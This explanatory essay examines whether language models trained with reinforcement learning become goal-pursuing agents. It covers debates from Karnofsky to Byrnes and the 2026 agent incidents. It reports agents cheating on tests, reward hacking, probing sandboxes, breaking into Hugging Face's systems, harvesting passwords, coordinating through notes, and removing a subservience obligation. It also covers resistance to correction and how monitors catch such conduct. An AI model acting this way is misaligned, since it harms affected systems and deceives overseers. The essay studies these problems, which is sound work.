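The experiments on o3 concern a language model, a kind of system that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003. A language model is first trained to predict text, and a system can predict something without trying to bring it about. A weather forecast predicts the temperature, for example, while a thermostat controls it. Whether the old fear applies to language models depends largely on how much they resemble the thermostat, and on whether reinforcement learning (RL) increases that resemblance.

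### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put this distinction at the centre of a long critique of MIRI in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes to a destination and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting it. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent may begin with the same calculation, which finds the action A that would do most to increase some measure P. They differ in the next step:

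agent: do A

tool: tell the user about A, the alternatives and the reasons for preferring A

Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software worked as a tool, and he criticised MIRI for neglecting the possibility that advanced AI might work the same way. If someone asked such a tool how to make as many paperclips as possible, it would at worst produce an alarming document.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is safe mainly because drivers know what a good route is. With a far more capable planner, people might follow a plan whose effects no one could work out. This is a good reason not to trust a tool blindly, but it does not make the tool an agent, since people still have to approve its plans.

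That approval also makes tools inconvenient. If a job has 200 steps and a person takes a minute to approve each one, the checking adds more than three hours to work that a machine might finish in minutes. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would turn into agents because companies would remove the person to save time and money. He also argued that systems that choose their own actions would learn better, because they could decide which data to gather and what to calculate next.

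Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, defended a version of the tool in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might design computer chips while another tested the designs. Together the services could do almost anything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, but none would have a goal that covered the whole. Drexler also warned against confusing RL systems with agents that seek reward, three years before Turner made a similar argument.

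Branwen's prediction has held up better than Drexler's. By 2026 companies were selling language models as agents that run programs, browse the web and work for hours without asking permission. In a comment on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a December 2024 essay by Nadav Brandes, one reader pointed out that turning a language model into an agent requires only that the model be smart enough and be told to keep pursuing a goal with whatever tools are available. The reader doubted that even a law would prevent this, because people want a system that does their work instead of telling them how to do it.

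Nobody can therefore count on language models remaining tools. But an agent made with a one-line instruction has, as far as the instruction shows, only the goal that the user gave it. The paperclip argument also requires that the agent pursue its goal without restraint and that the goal leave out human welfare.

### Why language models seemed safer

In a 2023 interview, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, recalled that a few years earlier researchers had expected to train RL agents on a large collection of games and other simulated worlds. Such agents might have become very clever without understanding language, morality or what people care about. Language models, by contrast, could explain what a given moral philosophy would recommend, and developers could change the models' behaviour with fairly little data. Leike counted this as good news for alignment.

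It removes one difficulty from the original story, in which programmers had to describe human values to a machine that knew nothing about them. But a machine can still understand what people want without adopting it as a goal. Leike told 80,000 Hours that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would not be enough for much smarter systems, because it relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. A model trained this way might learn to avoid only the mistakes that people would notice, when developers want it to avoid all the mistakes it can detect.

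The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini gave a more detailed reason for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do next. In one example, researchers at Stanford and Google simulated a town of 25 characters and wrote into one character's description that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. She then invited other characters, and some of them came.

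Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built on language models avoid three problems of earlier RL agents. Designers can state a goal in English instead of turning it into a reward. Because the agent doesn't have to learn its goal by trial and error, it is less likely to learn the wrong one, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. People can also read the agent's plans.

All three advantages depend on the stored sentences controlling what the agent does. The agent's language model does the reasoning, and since 2024 companies have used RL to change that model. In METR's tests, o3 cheated even though the goal was written in clear English and it could correctly state that its plan was not what the user intended.

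In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who both worked on machine learning, were optimistic because developers can read and adjust every weight in a network, test it in any situation they like and start again if they dislike the result. Parents and teachers can do none of this to a child, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Belrose and Pope also argued that human values appear throughout the training text, so a model should learn them early, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

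The comparison with children shows that crude methods can work on people, who already have social instincts, but not that better access compensates for the lack of them. Being able to adjust every weight is also less useful when nobody knows what most of the weights do. In practice developers adjust them to raise a score, so their control is only as good as the score. Still, Anthropic's experiment on cheating gives Belrose and Pope some support. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of its wider misconduct, which is the kind of simple fix they would expect to find.

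### Imitation and optimisation

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between language models and the paperclip maximiser. Salib and Goldstein argue that the classic writers on AI risk expected intelligence to improve through optimisation, the search for whatever scores best on some measure. They say the gains came largely from imitating people instead, and that a system that imitates people should end up with roughly human goals. They find it hard to imagine a chatbot neurotically counting and re-counting the paperclips it has fetched and consuming the world in the process.

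An invented example shows why it matters how a model acquires an ability. Suppose one programmer in 100 would fake a test result. A model that imitates programmers perfectly also fakes about one result in 100, and more practice at imitation does not raise that share. Suppose developers then reward the model whenever a test appears to pass, and each round of training doubles the odds of faking. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after seven rounds the model fakes more often than not.

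Yudkowsky objected in 2023 that language models learn to predict people, which is harder than imitating them. A scientist writing up an experiment only has to report what happened, but a model predicting the results section from the rest of the paper has to work it out, which may take more skill than the scientist has. He was right that a predictor's ability need not stop at the human level, but this gives no reason to think that it would have a goal of its own.

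Salib and Goldstein raise a more serious caveat themselves. They suggest that reasoning models may move back towards the strange behaviour that the early writers predicted, because developers train these models to reach correct answers, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to win games.

They also argue that human-like goals would not make AI safe, because people with ordinary goals fight wars over scarce resources. They propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, so that there is more to gain from cooperating than from fighting. This might help with a system that wants things it can buy, but it would do little to restrain a paperclip maximiser, which would keep to a contract only as long as doing so produced more paperclips.

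### What open-ended reinforcement learning changes

Brandes wrote his essay after reading reports that OpenAI had used RL to train o1 and o3. He had hoped companies would keep to what he called pure language modelling. He worried about open-ended RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems by any route. He did not object to RLHF, since he thought it made models more helpful without making them much more capable.

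He thought a pure language model was fairly safe for three reasons. It learns from text that people wrote, so little pushes it beyond human intelligence. It chooses one word at a time and gains nothing from a long-term plan. When it reasons in writing, people can follow the steps. Open-ended RL weakens each of these protections, because it rewards planning ahead and sets no limit at human ability. It also rewards written reasoning only for the final answer, so the steps need not reflect how the model reached that answer and might even carry hidden information that helps the model.

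One reader disagreed about written reasoning. At any given level of overall ability, he or she preferred a weaker text generator that reasons at length to a stronger one that does everything internally, because people can read more of the work. Another reader replied that the written steps show only part of a hidden process. Brandes thought it was a mistake to hold ability fixed, since the main danger of RL is that it makes models more capable.

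Events have since supported both sides. Models trained with a lot of RL have cheated and lied more strategically than Brandes had seen any model do by 2024, but their written reasoning has remained surprisingly informative. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents wrote that they probably didn't have permission for what they were doing. OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's current monitoring system, which reads such reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

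### Learning from experience instead of people

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, want to go much further than o3. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that the next generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience rather than from human data.

Silver and Sutton propose taking the reward from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit each user. For someone who asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

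Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of RL agents that resemble the brain, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agreed that future AI would probably learn this way but thought the plan for controlling it would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and then prevent them from switching the agent off.

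Byrnes accepts that developers can respond to users' complaints today by changing the reward. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they dislike the result, turn it off and adjust the reward. He expects this method to go on producing impressive and profitable agents for a long time. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle to plan around, like a person who packs lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. An agent might also resist a change to its reward because it has learned to want something other than what would feel rewarding, and acts to protect it. Some alcoholics take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant for the same reason.

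Byrnes expects such agents to be indifferent to people by default. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want some. Similarly, an RL agent can learn everything about what people value without coming to value it. Most people do pick up some of what others value, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts that nobody knows how to build into a machine. He argues that language models are an exception because pretraining turns what the model observes directly into what it does. A model that has read a lot of polite text writes politely, even if nothing has rewarded it for doing so. He therefore takes a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence of real good behaviour, but he would not take apparent kindness as evidence in the agents that Silver and Sutton describe.

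Byrnes's argument depends on agents becoming uncorrectable fairly suddenly. If they gradually get better at evading correction, their first attempts will be clumsy, and developers will be able to learn from them. Byrnes gives a good reason why the old method must fail eventually, but much less reason to think it will fail without warning. He was also too optimistic about the near future. In 2025 he expected companies to correct dishonesty like o3's very soon without any new ideas, but models were still cheating a year later.

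### Byrnes's argument about superintelligence

In February 2026, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) extended the argument to language models. Byrnes observes that a system which founds companies or invents new sciences cannot be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He considers two explanations plausible. The system may imitate people who already know what to do, or it may be consequentialist, meaning that it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Imitation produces roughly human behaviour, but a search for whatever works produces ruthlessness unless designers prevent it, because it turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

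The argument then divides:

- If language models keep getting most of their ability from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people have written. Some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence, by consequentialism.
- If somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, it will be by adding consequentialism to them.

In both cases superintelligence is ruthless by default. Byrnes thinks the first case is more likely. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented language, science and industry without outside help. He thinks today's models could not, because they would need some way to judge which new ideas were worth keeping. He expects that over the centuries this test of success would replace what the models had learned from people.

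Byrnes's claim that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation looked weaker within months. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. One discovery is far short of a new civilisation in a box, but no human had written the solution for the model to copy. Because this moves language models towards the second case, it does not refute the argument, but it does make that case the more important one to examine.

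Readers of Byrnes's essay had already asked why a consequentialist that starts from human writing should become ruthless, since most people pursue goals without being ruthless. One suggested character training, which teaches a model to act like a principled person, and thought it more than 50% likely that developers could preserve that character by repeating the training as the model learned. Another expected developers to use a mix of rewards, some from other equally capable AIs that would watch for deception.

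Byrnes replied that character training works only while a model stays close to human text. A model that reads "I will be honest" goes on to be honest because people who write this usually are. If people always lied after writing those words, the same training would produce a model that lies. He argued that the link between the words and the behaviour should weaken as learning from results changes the model. A separate judge with fixed weights would keep the link, but a powerful learner would eventually find ways to fool the judge.

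This is a coherent account of how good character could wear away, but nobody knows how much learning that would take. When a reader asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent after RL came to dominate training, he answered that the amount of computing power used for RL was the wrong measure. He cares about whether RL has diluted the effects of pretraining until they are irrelevant. That may be the right quantity, but no one has a way to measure it, so good behaviour in the models of the next few years would count for little against his view. The optimists' view is easier to test, because a decline in character as RL increases would be evidence against it.

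### The misconduct of 2026

By 2026 researchers could study real agents instead of relying on imagined ones. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. Because the catalogue includes only known cases, it cannot show how common such behaviour is, and it would miss any agent that concealed its actions well.

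OpenAI has published the largest set of cases from a single company. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure policy in September. Four more followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. By October, it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, including some in which agents reached data or systems they had no permission to use.

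One OpenAI case links misconduct to a deliberate training choice. The model that disproved the Erdős conjecture was meant to work alone for very long periods. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), OpenAI trained it not to give up, and it treated the limits of its isolated test environment as obstacles to overcome. The persistence that helped it with a hard geometry problem therefore also made it harder to contain. OpenAI noticed the behaviour, suspended access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and restored access under monitoring.

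Other organisations had similar trouble. Scientific American reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents in its tests sometimes went beyond their instructions, even when they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and some of its instructions contained mistakes. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

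OpenAI's pause applied specifically to RL. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The reasons it gave were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers more strongly and extend its monitoring.

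OpenAI's stated reasons for the pause were mainly about containment. During RL training, models run code and use other software, so a model that is good at hacking can do damage before it is released. Pausing RL is a natural response to that danger whatever the models' goals are, so the pause need not be an admission that RL turns models into paperclip maximisers. However, OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and its later investigation found that RL had contributed to the problem.

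### Persistence at a task or a lasting goal

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in provides the best evidence of what the agents were pursuing. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the break-in: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting goals from one another. It illustrated reward hacking with the boat that had circled the lagoon ten years earlier. During one training run that helped produce the main model involved, the model tried more often to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and training rewarded some of these attempts.

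Much of the record looks like single-minded pursuit of a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems. This 22% of the problems accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so the agents that went furthest were mostly the ones that were stuck. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, attempts to break into its systems could fall more than 100-fold. An agent with a fixed goal of its own might behave better under supervision, but unless it was pretending, it would have no obvious reason to stop trying to break in because its instructions had changed.

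Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answer they needed, because they had read online that the test also checked *how* an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version did not contain that check. This behaviour resembles that of Bostrom's machine, which has made its million paperclips and keeps counting them in case it is wrong. Salib and Goldstein had found such behaviour hard to imagine in a language model. But unlike the machine's doubts, which no sensible person would share, the agents' doubt was reasonable, since the published test did include the check.

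Other findings fit the task explanation less well. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and began gathering passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this, although the agents were seeking means to solve test problems and showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. Agents working on separate problems also left one another notes, and agents that read them tended to take up the aim they described. A plan could therefore outlast the agent that started it, partly because of the notes. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

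Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and did not join in. When one agent proposed a polite email asking the owner of some data for access, and raised an ethical concern about sending it, the reply on the board rejected the idea. Copies of a model with one overriding goal in its weights should not disagree so much about whether to pursue it. The disagreement suggests that the agents had several competing tendencies, including something like ethical restraint, and that the situation determined which one prevailed.

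The evidence therefore suggests that the agents were persisting at a task rather than pursuing a lasting goal of their own. It cannot rule out such a goal, because investigators relied heavily on what the agents wrote, and an agent hiding its aims would not write them down. Forlini reported that in September OpenAI also disclosed a case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The phrase suggests a wish for independence, but an agent might also remove such an obligation because it was an obstacle to its task.

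The difference affects what people should expect next. If an agent's aim ends with its task, it has no reason to behave well in one job so that it can seize power in another, and testing it on many tasks should reveal most of its faults. An agent with a lasting goal might pass every test while it waited. But Scientific American makes the fair point that an agent with a broad enough goal and access to the real world can cause damage without an independent agenda, and Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the same intrusion whichever explanation is correct.

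### From games to language models

Safety researchers had changed what they studied well before these incidents. In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues gathered the field's papers and forum posts, used a computer to sort them by content, and identified five main groups. One, which they called agent alignment, dealt with systems that act in an environment and usually learn by RL. Another, tool alignment, dealt with systems that turn an input into an output, with language models as the main example. The other three covered theoretical foundations, the governance of AI and human values. Karnofsky's distinction had become a division between groups of researchers.

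Safety research then shifted strongly towards language models. In 2025 Byrnes estimated that more than 90% of researchers working on the safety of advanced AI were focused on them, and he described his own work on RL agents as a lonely pursuit. This is one person's impression, and he has an interest in saying that others neglect his subject. But AI research as a whole had also moved towards language models, which supports the general trend he described.

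Leike's career followed the same path. He wrote his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. At DeepMind he tested game-playing agents and helped to develop RLHF. In 2021 he moved to OpenAI, where he worked on language models. In July 2023 he became joint head of a team that aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year, but most of the field has shared its assumption that future systems would descend from language models.

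Several ideas carried over from earlier reinforcement learning agents to language models, including RLHF. Researchers who had studied a boat circling a lagoon now study models that tamper with their tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a cleaning robot to illustrate the problem of how people can judge work that is too long or difficult to check. This problem became more urgent when models began to write whole programs. Leike still proposed using AI to help the people judging, for example by pointing out possible bugs for a person to confirm.

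Researchers also gave up much of their earlier work, and gridworlds, quantilisers and proofs about ideal agents now receive little attention compared with studies of language models. MIRI, which had sponsored much of the theory, announced in 2024 that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" to theorems about power-seeking because he had accepted that RL produces reward maximisers. He may be too hard on himself, since the agents that collected passwords before they knew what they would need them for behaved much as one would expect from those theorems, even if nobody could have used the theorems to predict which models would do it.

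Safe exploration, the problem of the cleaning robot and the electrical socket, also became much less relevant with chatbots, because a chatbot that writes a bad sentence during training harms nobody. It has become relevant again with agents that can reach real computers while they learn. OpenAI has responded by isolating these agents and monitoring them closely, and it estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being checked.

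OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. This raises the same difficulty that Soares and colleagues found with rewarding an agent for shutting down. Suppose solving a problem earns 1 and stopping earns 0.3. A model with a 20% chance of solving the problem honestly does better on average by stopping, but if it also sees a way to cheat with a 50% chance of success, it does better by cheating. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.6 makes stopping better than cheating, but the model then also gives up on problems it had a 50% chance of solving honestly. A grader can avoid this by rewarding stopping only when the task is impossible, but nobody may have known whether the hardest problems in the July test were.
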